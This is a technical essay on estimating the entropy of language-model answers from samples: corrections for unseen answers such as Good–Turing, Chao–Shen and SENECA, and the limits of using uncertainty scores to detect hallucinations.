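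A language model could behave like this if, once in a million answers, it malfunctioned and output 9,200 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Such strings have an entropy of about 100,000 nats, so the malfunction would add about 0.1 nats to the entropy of the response distribution. If the malfunction always produced the same string, it would add almost nothing. A sample of a thousand answers would almost certainly miss the malfunction, like the rare answer "Dublin", and would then contain no evidence of which case holds.

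### A limit on the number of answers

Knowing that a question has at most k possible answers rules out such hidden blocks. Learning the whole distribution takes a number of samples proportional to k, but estimating its entropy, a single number, takes fewer. In *Estimating the Unseen* (2011), Valiant and Valiant proved that a number of samples proportional to k/ln k is sufficient and necessary to estimate entropy within a fixed error.

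Valiant and Valiant's method uses only the *fingerprint* of the sample, which is the number of answers that appeared once, twice, and so on. It searches for a distribution that would typically produce the same fingerprint, then computes that distribution's entropy. To show that no method can work with substantially fewer samples, they construct two distributions with clearly different entropies whose fingerprints are almost impossible to tell apart.

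Wu and Yang (2014), in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*, work out how the error depends on both k and N. Apart from constant factors, these are the squared errors for the hardest distribution over k answers:

plug-in estimate: (k/N)² + (ln k)²/N

best possible estimate: (k/(N ln k))² + (ln k)²/N

In each line, the first term comes from bias and the second from random variation. The best estimate reduces only the bias. To do this, Wu and Yang reverse Paninski's argument. Polynomials do have unbiased estimators, so they replace the entropy formula with a polynomial close to it. The bias is then no larger than the gap between the polynomial and the entropy formula. A higher-degree polynomial fits more closely but makes the estimate more variable, so the degree has to balance the two errors.

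With a million possible answers, k/ln k is about 72,000. Ignoring the unknown constants, that is about 14 times fewer samples than the plug-in estimate needs. For mutual information, k is the number of possible pairs. Fifty UK cities make 2,500 pairs, so k/ln k is about 320.

The limit on the error holds for every distribution over k answers, so subtracting it from the estimate gives a guaranteed lower bound on entropy. This is consistent with the ceiling from McAllester and Stratos, because the entropy of k answers is at most ln k, which is only slightly more than ln N when the number of samples N is about k/ln k. For free text, even a strict limit on length leaves k far too large for the bound to be useful.

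These are also worst-case figures. *Data Amplification* (2019) points out that far fewer samples may be enough when a distribution is concentrated on a small part of its possible values or falls off exponentially. But the guarantee then depends on knowing in advance that the distribution has one of these properties.

### A thin tail

Entropy can be estimated with a manageable number of samples even when the set of possible answers is unlimited, if rare answers have little total probability. Antos and Kontoyiannis analyze the error of plug-in entropy when the probability of the i-th most likely answer falls roughly as 1/i^q. For q between 1 and 2, the error shrinks as N^(−(q−1)/q), where N is the number of samples. With q = 1.5, the exponent is −1/3, so reducing the error tenfold takes a thousand times as many samples. With q = 1.1, it takes a hundred billion times as many. For q of 2 or more,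 the error shrinks at nearly the rate of 1/√N.

*Dimension-Free Empirical Entropy Estimation* (Cohen, Koolyk and colleagues, 2021) uses a weaker assumption, an upper limit on an "information moment". Entropy is the average of −ln Q(y), and an information moment is the average of a higher power of −ln Q(y), such as its square. Under this assumption, the paper bounds the error of an estimate from a finite sample, even when the set of possible answers is infinite, and these bounds can be computed from the sample.

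The malfunctioning model shows why such an assumption helps. Its random strings appear only once in a million answers, but their −ln Q(y) is about 100,000, so they raise the average square by about 10,000. If the average square were known to be at most 100, answers with a total probability of one in a million could contribute at most √(100/1,000,000) = 0.01 nats to the entropy, and missing them would matter little. But a sample can't confirm the assumption, for the same reason it can't reveal the malfunction.

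### Probabilities of the sampled answers

Many language models provide the probability of each answer along with its text, which removes the ceiling on how much entropy a sample can guarantee. Suppose a hundred sampled answers each have probability e⁻⁵⁰. From the text alone, no method could reliably guarantee more than about 14 nats of entropy. With the probabilities, one can average −ln Q(y) over the sample, counting any value above 50 as 50 so that a few extreme values can't distort the average. Capping can only lower the true average, so a lower limit on the capped average is also a lower limit on the entropy. In this example, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees at least 42 nats.

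Mutual information still has a ceiling, because it also depends on the probability of the second answer averaged over all possible first answers, and a sample covers only a few of those. A model might have e⁵⁰ equally likely first answers, each of which completely determines the second. If every first answer leads to a different second answer, the mutual information is 50 nats. If the first answers lead to only 340,000 different second answers in equal shares, it is 12.7 nats. In both cases, a hundred sampled pairs will probably contain no repeats. The sampled probabilities will then be the same, because each second answer has probability 1 after its own first answer and 0 after the other 99.

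Knowing the model's probabilities does not raise the ceiling for D(Q‖P), because the first theorem from McAllester and Stratos already assumes that the statistician knows all of them.

### The difference of entropies

Entropy is much easier to bound from above than from below, because no predictor's expected log loss is lower than the entropy, and a sample gives an estimate of that loss. If the loss on a single text has an upper limit, the error of the estimate shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of texts sampled. Suppose the limit is 500 nats per text and the average loss over 10,000 texts is 200 nats. With 95% confidence, the entropy is then at most 207 nats, but the same sample can't guarantee a lower bound above about 23 nats.

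McAllester and Stratos explain the asymmetry by pointing out that a large lower bound on the entropy of text would prove that no future predictor could achieve a loss below that bound. They don't find it surprising that a sample can't prove this.

As a practical alternative they propose the *difference-of-entropies* estimator. It trains one predictor on the second texts alone and another that also sees the first text of each pair, then subtracts the second predictor's loss from the first's. Each loss is an entropy plus the predictor's average KL divergence from the truth, so

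estimate = mutual information + first predictor's divergence − second predictor's divergence

apart from sampling error. If the first predictor is worse, the estimate is too high, and if the second is worse, it is too low. Two upper bounds don't make a bound when one is subtracted from the other.

The estimator was very accurate in a test on artificial data with known mutual information. The data were pairs of 128 correlated numbers. Each method trained for 3,000 steps on 128 pairs at a time, so ln N for a single step was 4.85. The contrastive method in the last column picks an item's true partner out of a batch, and its estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size.

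| True mutual information (nats) | Difference of entropies | MINE | Contrastive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 4.19 | 2.57 | 2.73 |
| 18.41 | 18.38 | 9.38 | 4.82 |
| 106.29 | 104.18 | 34.56 | 4.85 |

These are best-case results for every method, because McAllester and Stratos tuned the settings to bring each final estimate as close as possible to the true value. The predictors in the second column also correctly assumed normally distributed data. A version that wrongly assumed a logistic distribution did just as well, with 104.16 in the last row.

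For real text, the true value is unknown. The estimate was 120 bits (83 nats) for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits (38 nats) for English sentences and their German translations. When McAllester and Stratos shuffled the pairs, so that the true value should have been about 0, the estimates were −2.4 and −2.6 bits. Mutual information can't be negative, so these small errors also confirm that the method gives no strict bound.

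When a language model answers the same question repeatedly, the second predictor can be the model itself with the first answer in its prompt. Its divergence is then exactly 0, because the second answers are sampled from its own probabilities. The first predictor still has to approximate the distribution of second answers averaged over all first answers. Any error in that approximation raises the estimate of the mutual information, so apart from sampling error the estimate is an upper bound. A warning needs a lower bound, because an upper bound could exceed the model's true distance from the reference.

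## How are answers that never appeared in the sample counted?

For short factual questions, grouping answers by meaning brings scores below the upper limits on what a sample can guarantee. But a sample of ten answers can still miss many others the model might give, so the plug-in entropy is too low on average. Ecologists have the same problem when their traps miss species, and researchers now apply ecologists' corrections to language models.

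### From wordings to meanings

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced *semantic entropy*, the entropy of a model's answers after grouping them by meaning, so that different wordings of "Leeds" count as one answer. Computing it involves sampling several answers, grouping them, and calculating the entropy of the groups' probabilities. The grouping usually relies on a small language model that classifies whether one text *entails* another, meaning that the second follows from the first. Two answers go in the same group if each entails the other.

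If only the text of the answers is available, each group's probability is estimated as its share of the sample, so a group with five of the ten answers gets 0.5. This is a plug-in estimate. If the model's probabilities are also available, each group's probability can be calculated by adding up the probabilities of its sampled wordings, then dividing by the total for all groups so that they sum to 1.

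That division discards evidence about the missing answers. *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda, 2025) gives an example in which a hypothetical model is asked where St. Peter's Basilica and the Sistine Chapel are. The model starts its answer with "vatican" 80% of the time, then stops with probability 0.6 or adds "city" with probability 0.4. So "vatican" has a probability of 0.48 and "vatican city" 0.32, which leaves 0.2 for answers outside the sample. After the division, the single group containing both sampled answers has probability 1 and the entropy is 0.

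The leftover 0.2 is an upper limit on the probability of unseen meanings, because some unseen wordings may also mean the Vatican. This limit has no sampling error, but it is useless for long answers, because any single wording of a paragraph is so improbable that the leftover is always close to 1.

In practice the two versions of semantic entropy hardly differ. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared the group probabilities from the two versions and found that the KL divergence was nearly always well below 0.01. Both versions underestimate the entropy by about the same amount.

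### How the grouping errs

Sorting can go wrong by splitting one meaning into two groups, which raises the entropy, or by merging two meanings into one, which lowers it. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested common comparison methods on sets of 1,000 answer pairs. Entailment models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." General-purpose text encoders had the opposite problem, giving 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the one fact that mattered.

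Checks against human judgment are only slightly more reassuring. The entailment method that McCabe and colleagues used agreed with a human annotator on 85% of pairs of answers when a question had drawn several different answers, and on 89% when all the answers meant the same thing. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits in which a large language model sorted answers to short factual questions by meaning with about 94% accuracy. Its most common mistake was splitting long-winded refusals into separate groups.

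Entailment doesn't always work better than comparing the text of the answers. *Anchor and Check* (2026) replaced exact matching with an entailment model, which lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points on two sets of short-answer questions. In an audit of 200 merged pairs, 8% of the merges were clearly wrong.

### Estimating the missing mass

The *missing mass* is the total probability of all the answers that haven't appeared in the sample. It is also the chance that the next answer will be new. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the missing mass, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of groups that appeared exactly once, divided by the sample size N.

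This works because an answer is new compared with all the others exactly when it is the only member of its group. The share of such answers is therefore the share that would have been new if each had been drawn last. If ten answers fall into five groups with counts of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, three of the ten are the only members of their groups, so the estimated missing mass is 0.3.

The algebra shows how large the bias is. A group with probability p is absent from a sample of N with probability (1 − p)^N, so the average missing mass is

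Σ p(1 − p)^N

The same group appears exactly once with probability Np(1 − p)^(N−1). Adding this up over all groups and dividing by N gives the average of the Good–Turing estimate:

Σ p(1 − p)^(N−1)

On average, the estimate equals the average missing mass for a sample with one answer fewer. It is therefore slightly too high on average, but never by more than 1/N for a sample of N answers. For ten answers, the largest possible bias is 0.039.

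Chance is a much bigger source of error. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is within

1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N)

of the missing mass. The first term covers the bias. The second combines two kinds of luck, since both the missing mass and the number of groups seen once vary from sample to sample. At 95% confidence the limit is 1.70 for ten answers, which rules out nothing, because a probability can't be off by more than 1. For a hundred answers it is 0.52. Getting it down to 0.1 takes about 2,600.

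Typical errors are smaller than this guarantee suggests. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the worst-case mean squared error for N answers is between 0.608/N and 0.617/N. With ten answers, that means a typical error of roughly 0.25, so an estimate of 0.3 could easily come from a missing mass of 0.1 or 0.5. Small missing masses are especially hard to estimate with low relative error, and *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator can do this reliably without assumptions about the distribution.

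The estimate is much more precise for training data, where N can be in the millions. Kalai and colleagues use it to predict errors about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out from a pattern. The share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training data is an estimate of the share that never appear. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model after only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved an earlier version of this result for models that never decline to answer.

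### How many answers are possible

Dividing the number of groups seen by the estimated coverage (1 minus the missing mass) gives a rough count of all the groups. For the sample of ten, that is 5/(1 − 0.3), or about 7. The calculation assumes that unseen groups are about as probable as the seen ones. The true number may be far higher, because unseen groups are usually rarer and many of them could share the missing mass of 0.3.

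Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, estimate the number of unseen answers from much larger samples. They asked language models for 20 mathematical theorems at a time, up to 30,000 times, and kept only the names that reference sites confirmed. They then used a smoothed form of Good–Turing, which also uses theorems named more than once, to estimate how many more theorems would appear in a hundred times as many answers. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 against 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 against 1,189). The method assumes that answers are independent, but the 20 theorems in one reply are not, because a model usually avoids repeating itself.

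### The Chao–Shen correction

To measure species diversity, Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen proposed a two-part correction to the plug-in entropy in 2003.

The first part scales down the observed frequencies. If unseen groups have 0.3 of the probability, the seen groups have 0.7, so an observed frequency of 0.5 becomes 0.35.

The second part makes up for the groups that the sample missed. A group with probability p appears at least once in N answers with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Dividing each seen group's contribution to the entropy by this probability lets it stand in for similar groups that didn't appear. The corrected entropy is

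−Σ p ln p / [1 − (1 − p)^N]

where the sum runs over the seen groups and p is the scaled frequency. With the true probabilities in place of the scaled frequencies, this formula would be right on average.

| Times seen | Frequency | Scaled frequency | Chance of appearing in ten answers | Plug-in contribution | Corrected contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 99% | 0.347 | 0.372 |
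| 2 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 78% | 0.322 | 0.353 |
| 1 (three groups, each) | 0.1 | 0.07 | 52% | 0.230 | 0.361 |
| Total | | | | 1.36 | 1.81 |

Almost all of the increase comes from the three groups seen once. Each had about an even chance of appearing, so the correction counts it nearly twice.

This makes the corrected entropy sensitive to grouping mistakes. If the sorting step wrongly separates one answer from the largest group, the counts become 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The plug-in entropy rises by 0.25 nats to 1.61, while the corrected entropy rises by 0.37 nats to 2.18.

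The correction also fails at both extremes. If all ten answers differ, the estimated missing mass is 1 and the formula reduces to zero divided by zero. If all ten agree, the corrected and plug-in entropies are both 0, so the correction doesn't help detect a false answer that the model always repeats.

### Two newer estimators

McCabe and colleagues propose a *hybrid* estimator that avoids the first of these failures. It uses a second count of the possible answers, the *spectral count*, computed from the entailment model's confidence scores instead of its yes/no verdicts. Two answers that partly overlap in meaning add less to this count than two unrelated ones. The hybrid count is the larger of the Good–Turing and spectral counts, or the spectral count alone if every answer is different. The number of groups seen, divided by the hybrid count, then replaces the coverage in the Chao–Shen formula.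 But the spectral count can't exceed the number of answers in the sample, so when all ten answers differ, it doesn't show how many more there might be.

SENECA, from McCabe and Huang, replaces the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass. For any guess m at the missing mass, it scales the seen frequencies by 1 − m and spreads m evenly over an estimated number of unseen groups. It then puts these probabilities into the formula for the average missing mass, Σ p(1 − p)^N, and looks for the m that equals the result. It uses this m in the Chao–Shen formula.

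For the sample of ten, the missing mass is 0.20 if we assume two unseen groups and 0.30 if we assume five. The entropy is less sensitive to this assumption. With two unseen groups it is 1.80, almost the same as the Chao–Shen value.

### Accuracy of the corrected entropy

McCabe and colleagues tested the corrections on five language models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, using three standard question sets and one of their own, POTATO. GPT-4-turbo wrote POTATO's questions to have several right answers, and a human annotator removed duplicates and questions with only one right answer. One question asks for a piece by Beethoven and has hundreds of right answers.

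The true entropy of a language model's answers is unknown, so the benchmark is semantic entropy computed from 100 answers. The table gives the mean squared error of estimates from ten answers, measured against this benchmark, for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

| Questions | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
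| POTATO | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 1.64 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The hybrid estimator had the lowest error for all five models on all four question sets. Still, a squared error of 0.78 means a typical error of 0.88 nats, more than the entropy of a coin flip. The benchmark is itself a plug-in estimate, so it is probably too low, especially on questions with many possible answers. It also depends on the same entailment model to group answers, so grouping errors may not show up.

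A correction can also overestimate the entropy. Gemma 3 almost always repeated the same answer to each of three POTATO questions, but the first ten answers to each included one rare alternative. Counts of 9 and 1 give a plug-in entropy of 0.33 and a Chao–Shen estimate of 0.53, while the benchmark for these questions was below 0.05.

McCabe and Huang avoided the benchmark problem by simulating 72 distributions with known entropy. The distributions came from eight families and had 2 to 50 possible answers, and each sample contained ten answers. These are the root-mean-square errors, in nats, for three of the families, averaged over the cases with more than ten possible answers.

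| Distribution | Plug-in | James–Stein | Chao–Shen | SENECA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers equally likely | 1.39 | 1.35 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Probability falls as 1/rank | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Probability falls as 1/rank^1.5 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

SENECA had the lowest error in all eight families when there were more than ten possible answers. When there were ten or fewer, the differences were small, and the James–Stein estimator, which pulls the observed frequencies towards equal ones, was sometimes better. These results are strong evidence that corrections improve entropy estimates, at least up to 50 possible answers.

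### Why better entropy need not mean better detection

Entropy measures how much a model's answers vary, not how far they are from the truth, so a more accurate estimate of it may be no better at flagging false answers. The correction may also leave the ranking of scores unchanged. Ten answers can form only 42 combinations of group sizes, from all alike to all different, and a score that uses only those sizes gives each combination a single value. If a correction keeps the combinations in the same order, it can't change the AUROC.

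A correction that changes the order can make it worse. The plug-in entropy is 0.69 for a sample of ten answers split 5 and 5, and 0.64 for one split 8, 1 and 1, so the even split looks more uncertain. The Chao–Shen values are 0.69 and 1.00, which reverses the order, because the two answers that appeared only once are evidence of others that were not sampled. The new order may be correct for the entropy. But if the question has one right answer, at least five answers in the even split are wrong, while eight in the other sample could be right.

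The detection results from McCabe and colleagues fit this explanation. They ranked eleven scores by how well each separated wrong answers from right ones and computed a 95% confidence interval for each rank.

| Score | Information beyond group sizes | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral count | Degrees of similarity | 1–3 |
| Hybrid count | Degrees of similarity | 1–4 |
| Hybrid entropy | Degrees of similarity | 4–5 |
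| Chao–Shen entropy | None | 7–11 |
| Plug-in entropy | None | 7–11 |
| Semantic entropy with probabilities | The model's probabilities | 7–11 |

The Chao–Shen correction reduced the squared error on BioASQ by about 40% for Gemma 2, but it ranked indistinguishably from the uncorrected version across the detection tests. Six scores did better. Five of them also used the similarity between answers, and two of those five count possible answers instead of measuring entropy. The sixth, the entropy of the exact wordings, ranked 3–4; it uses the model's probabilities and ignores meaning.

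McCabe and Huang found much the same with five models of up to 32 billion parameters and six question sets. SENECA and four other corrected estimators all had a higher combined AUROC than plain semantic entropy, but their scores were within about 0.00055 of one another. One of these estimators, James–Stein, had nearly three times SENECA's error in the simulations when many answers were equally likely. A version of SENECA that used the spectral count did better, ranking third overall behind the spectral count itself and the hybrid entropy.

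### Detection on smaller budgets

Corrections for unseen answers may matter more when fewer than ten answers are sampled. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (Pan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces SHADE, which combines an extended Good–Turing estimate with a smoothed version of the spectral count. Pan and colleagues measured how far SHADE's count of meanings was from the number found in 100 answers, and its AUROC in detecting wrong answers, averaged over four question sets.

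| Answers sampled | Counting error, groups seen | Counting error, SHADE | AUROC, plug-in entropy | AUROC, SHADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.18 | 2.86 | 0.671 | 0.694 |
| 8 | 3.83 | 2.83 | 0.703 | 0.709 |
| 10 | 3.65 | 3.01 | 0.705 | 0.694 |

SHADE's counts were more accurate at every sample size, but with ten answers it detected errors less well than the plug-in entropy. These AUROC differences deserve some caution, because the paper also reports an AUROC of only 0.639 with five answers and 0.649 with ten for discrete semantic entropy, which, as the paper defines it, is the same plug-in calculation.

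The model's own probabilities can help more, as long as the method doesn't rescale them to add up to 1. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) starts from a prior distribution for the number of different meanings the answers to a question are likely to have, learned from 200 example questions. The method updates this prior with the group sizes, and requires each group's probability to be at least the total probability of its sampled wordings, which is 0.8 in the Vatican example. It then averages the entropy over all the distributions that remain plausible, and samples more answers only if this estimate is still too uncertain.

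Ciosek and colleagues tested their method with three models and four question sets. With two answers per question, its average AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.68 for plug-in entropy. With five answers, it was 0.78 compared with 0.76. The larger gap at two answers makes sense, because plug-in entropy can take only two values there, 0 if the answers agree and ln 2 if they don't. When the method could choose how many answers to sample for each question, it needed 59% as many as standard semantic entropy to reach the same AUROC. The experiments measured only detection, so they don't show how close the estimates were to the true entropy, although the paper presents the results as better entropy estimation.

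Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues use the probability not covered by the sampled answers as a score by itself. On 500 TriviaQA questions with a 40-billion-parameter Falcon model, this score detected wrong answers about as well as the entropy of the wordings did, and it worked with a single sampled answer. They acknowledge that a model looks certain under this score if it splits its probability evenly between two sampled answers, because no probability is left over.

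Sampling more answers is the most direct way to reduce the missing mass, which is the total probability of the answers that never appeared in the sample, but it doesn't always improve detection. In *Anchor and Check*, semantic entropy from ten answers was no better than from five on three models, however the answers were grouped.

Improving how answers are compared may be more worthwhile than correcting for unseen ones. Hoche and colleagues trained a text encoder to recognize when two answers to a question give the same fact. Using it in existing scores improved 120 of 126 results, and the best version had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest earlier method. They built the training data from one model's answers to search-engine questions, after another model had marked the answers right or wrong. They assumed that all the right answers to a question mean the same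 thing. This is false for "Name a city in the UK", where the encoder would learn to group "Leeds" with "Cardiff". Grouping them might even help to detect errors, since neither answer is wrong, but the score would no longer be the entropy of the meanings of the model's answers.

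## What must be added before a score can be read as truth?

A corrected entropy describes a model's answers more accurately, but it still describes only the model. Concluding from a score that an answer is true requires three separate claims: that the response distribution is close to the reference, that the reference is truthful, and that this particular answer isn't an exception.

If the total variation distance between the model's and the reference's answer distributions is proven to be at most some limit, the model's rate of false answers is at most that limit plus the reference's own error rate. A user who asks for a UK city and gets "Dublin" can't use this bound to check that answer, because the distance is a single number for the whole question and is the same whether the model answers "Leeds" or "Dublin".

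A model can also match a reference that is itself wrong, for example by learning a popular misconception from its training text.

### A floor under the errors

Even with a perfectly truthful reference, a model fresh from its first stage of training can't be expected to match it on arbitrary facts such as birthdays. The floor that Kalai and colleagues put under its error rate, the share of these facts that appear only once in training, comes with three corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

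error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of the N training examples whose question appears only once, W is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ is a measure of miscalibration. For birthdays, W is 364. If s is 20% and δ is 0, the floor is 18% with 100 million training examples and 8% with a million, but the theorem gives no floor with ten thousand.

The proof turns the model into a classifier that accepts a proposed answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/W. The test contains equal numbers of true answers and random false ones. If a birthday never appeared in training, nothing distinguishes the true date from the other 364, so the classifier can only guess. Apart from the corrections, the model's error rate is at least twice the classifier's.

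Because this reference never answers falsely, the floor is also a lower bound on distance. An error rate of 18% means the average total variation is at least 0.18 and the average D(P‖Q) is at least −ln 0.82 = 0.20 nats. The actual distance may be much larger. Suppose a model matches the reference on 80% of birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for each of the unseen 20%. It is ln 365 = 5.90 nats from the reference on each unseen birthday, or 1.18 nats on average over all birthdays.

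The bound comes from counting training data, so it doesn't depend on how varied the model's answers are. It does depend on calibration, through the term δ, which compares the share of the model's own answers that have a probability above 1/W with the share of training answers that do. Minimizing log loss tends to keep δ small, because otherwise rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss. Later training can increase δ. GPT-4, for example, was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

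When δ is large, the theorem no longer guarantees that a model makes errors, but the model may still make them. For example, a model that confidently repeats one invented date for each unseen birthday still gets all those birthdays wrong. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, although its D(P‖Q) is infinite if the reference always gives the date.

### When a score is unrelated to correctness

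Judging a particular answer requires a score that tends to differ between right and wrong answers. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, use the term *proxy failure* for scores that measure the model's behaviour but have little relation to correctness. They prove that

|AUROC − ½| ≤ √(I / (2c(1 − c)))

where I is the mutual information between the score and correctness, and c is the share of answers that are right.

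The proof first shows that the gap between the AUROC and ½ can't exceed the total variation distance between the scores of right answers and the scores of wrong ones. Pinsker's inequality then limits that distance in terms of the mutual information I. If half the answers are right and I is 0.01 nats, the AUROC must lie between 0.36 and 0.64. Once I reaches 0.125 nats, the bound no longer restricts the AUROC.

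A score with an AUROC of 0.5 can sometimes still be used to identify every error. This happens if right answers all have middling scores, while half the wrong ones score very low and half very high.

Srey and colleagues also construct a case where entropy is useless. Suppose a model answers the diabetes question with "The missing hormone is insulin" half the time and "The missing hormone is cortisol" the other half. It is certain of every token except the one where the sentences diverge. The entropy is ln 2 at that token and 0 everywhere else, whichever answer the model gives. If both answers have the same number of tokens, any score computed from these entropies is identical for the right answer and the wrong one. (In the two-worlds argument, the truth changes and the model stays the same. Here the truth is fixed, and the right and wrong answers come from one model.)

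Srey and colleagues extend the result to less artificial models, which behave like this with probability 1 − λ and like any other language model with probability λ. The mutual information between entropy and correctness is then at most h(λ) + λ ln 2, where h(λ) is the entropy of a binary choice with probabilities λ and 1 − λ. For λ = 0.001 this bound is 0.0086 nats, which keeps the AUROC between 0.37 and 0.63 if half the answers are right. But such a model is still 99.9% artificial, so although the theorem proves that entropy can fail, how often it fails for real models has to be measured.

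### Anchoring a score to labelled answers

Srey and colleagues propose *truth anchoring*, which adds the missing information by training a small neural network on answers labelled right or wrong. The network takes an existing uncertainty score as its only input and outputs the probability that the answer is right.

They tested ten scores on five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. One measure was the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are sorted into ten bands by stated confidence. The table gives the average change for Ministral 3 8B, in percentage points. A fall in calibration error and a rise in AUROC are improvements.

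| Questions | Calibration error, all labels | AUROC, all labels | AUROC, 128 labels | AUROC, 32 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −17.5 | +3.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| SciQ (science) | −26.7 | +5.5 | +4.9 | −0.8 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | −21.6 | +2.7 | +0.3 | −6.1 |

Srey and colleagues conclude that 32 labels are enough for most of the benefit. That is fair for calibration, where 32 labels achieved 73% of the full reduction on TriviaQA and 83% on SciQ, but for ranking answers they were worse than no labels.

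A network can become better calibrated without learning anything about truth. With half the labels corrupted, the calibration error on TriviaQA fell by 22.8 points, more than with clean labels. If corrupting a label means flipping it, these labels contain no information about which answers are right. A network trained on them would learn to output about 50% every time, which is well calibrated if the language model is right about half the time.

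The AUROC gains are also uneven. On TriviaQA, two of the ten scores account for the whole average gain. Six didn't change at all, as expected, because a network that turns higher scores into higher probabilities doesn't change the ranking. Some of the largest gains came from reversing a score that pointed the wrong way. On SciQ, a score based on how the model's internal state changes from layer to layer went from 0.349 to 0.651, which is exactly what reversing it would give (1 − 0.349).

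The apparent proxy failure may come partly from how the researchers computed the scores. In their tests, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.43 on TriviaQA for Llama 3.1 8B, but *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski et al., 2025) reports 0.83 for the same model on questions from the same dataset.

The improved ranking does not transfer well either. When Srey and colleagues trained the network on one set of questions and tested it on another, the calibration error still fell by 13.9 points on average, but the AUROC rose by only 0.2. They note that reworking a single uninformative score cannot make it discriminate well. Combining two different scores helped, because the second could add information the first lacked.

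### A baseline of token entropies

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, use labels in a different way. They collect answers that a judge has marked right and record the entropy of the model's prediction at every token. This gives a baseline, F(h), the share of those tokens with an entropy of h or less. The *calibrated entropy score* of a new answer is

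√(F(average entropy) × F(highest entropy))

If an answer's average token entropy is higher than the entropy of 60% of the baseline tokens, and its highest token entropy is higher than that of 95% of them, the score is √(0.60 × 0.95) = 0.75. High scores are evidence of error. The baseline is a distribution of entropies and contains no answers, so it can't serve as the reference P.

The score comes with a proof that false alarms and missed errors become exponentially rarer as answers get longer, provided that the entropies of successive tokens are independent and that wrong answers have a higher average entropy than right ones. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an alarm threshold half a nat above the average for right answers, the proof limits the false alarm rate to 1.4% for answers of a thousand tokens, but only to 96% for answers of ten. The answers in the experiments typically had 4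 to 15 tokens.

Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight sets of questions. The score's median AUROC was 0.653, compared with 0.652 for average entropy alone. It had the third-best average rank among 17 methods, behind two that sample ten answers per question. It needs only one answer, so it takes little compute, but it is a weak detector.

Changing the labels did not change the median AUROC, which stayed at 0.653 when the baseline was built from all answers, right and wrong, and when it was built after flipping half the labels. Villani and colleagues present this as robustness to bad labels, but it also means that good labels add nothing. This is because F always rises with entropy, so F(average entropy) ranks answers in the same order as average entropy does, whatever the baseline. The labels can affect only the balance between the average and the highest entropy, while the assumption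 that high entropy indicates error comes from the formula.

The experiment measured AUROC on the same 500 answers that supplied the baseline. This is a weakness, but it can't have inflated the result much, because the labels make no difference. Villani and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on false data may show the same entropies for false answers as for true ones, in which case no test of this kind can work.

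### Are true examples enough?

The supervised baseline uses only correct answers. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* whether any detector could succeed with only true examples.

They imagine a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements that are true in it. One of these worlds is real, but the detector isn't told which. They treat the language model as the set of statements it can output, and it hallucinates if any of them is false in the real world. The detector receives true statements one at a time. An adversary chooses the order but must eventually include every true statement. The detector can also check whether any statement belongs to a given world or to the model's set. After each true statement, it guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if, from some point on, all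 its guesses are right.

A simple case shows how this can be impossible. Suppose the statements are numbered. In world 1 only statement 1 is true, in world 2 only the first two are true, and so on, and in one final world they are all true. The model can output every statement, so it hallucinates in every world but the final one. The adversary repeats statement 1 until the detector reports a hallucination, which it must eventually do in case world 1 is real. The adversary then repeats statement 2 until the detector reports another hallucination, and so on forever. This sequence includes every statement, so the real world must be the final one. The detector therefore reports hallucinations infinitely often in a world where the model never hallucinates.

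(The paper's own example is a list in which the true statements of world i are the multiples of i, and it says that no detector exists for this list. That is a mistake. The greatest common divisor of the examples eventually settles on i, which identifies the world.)

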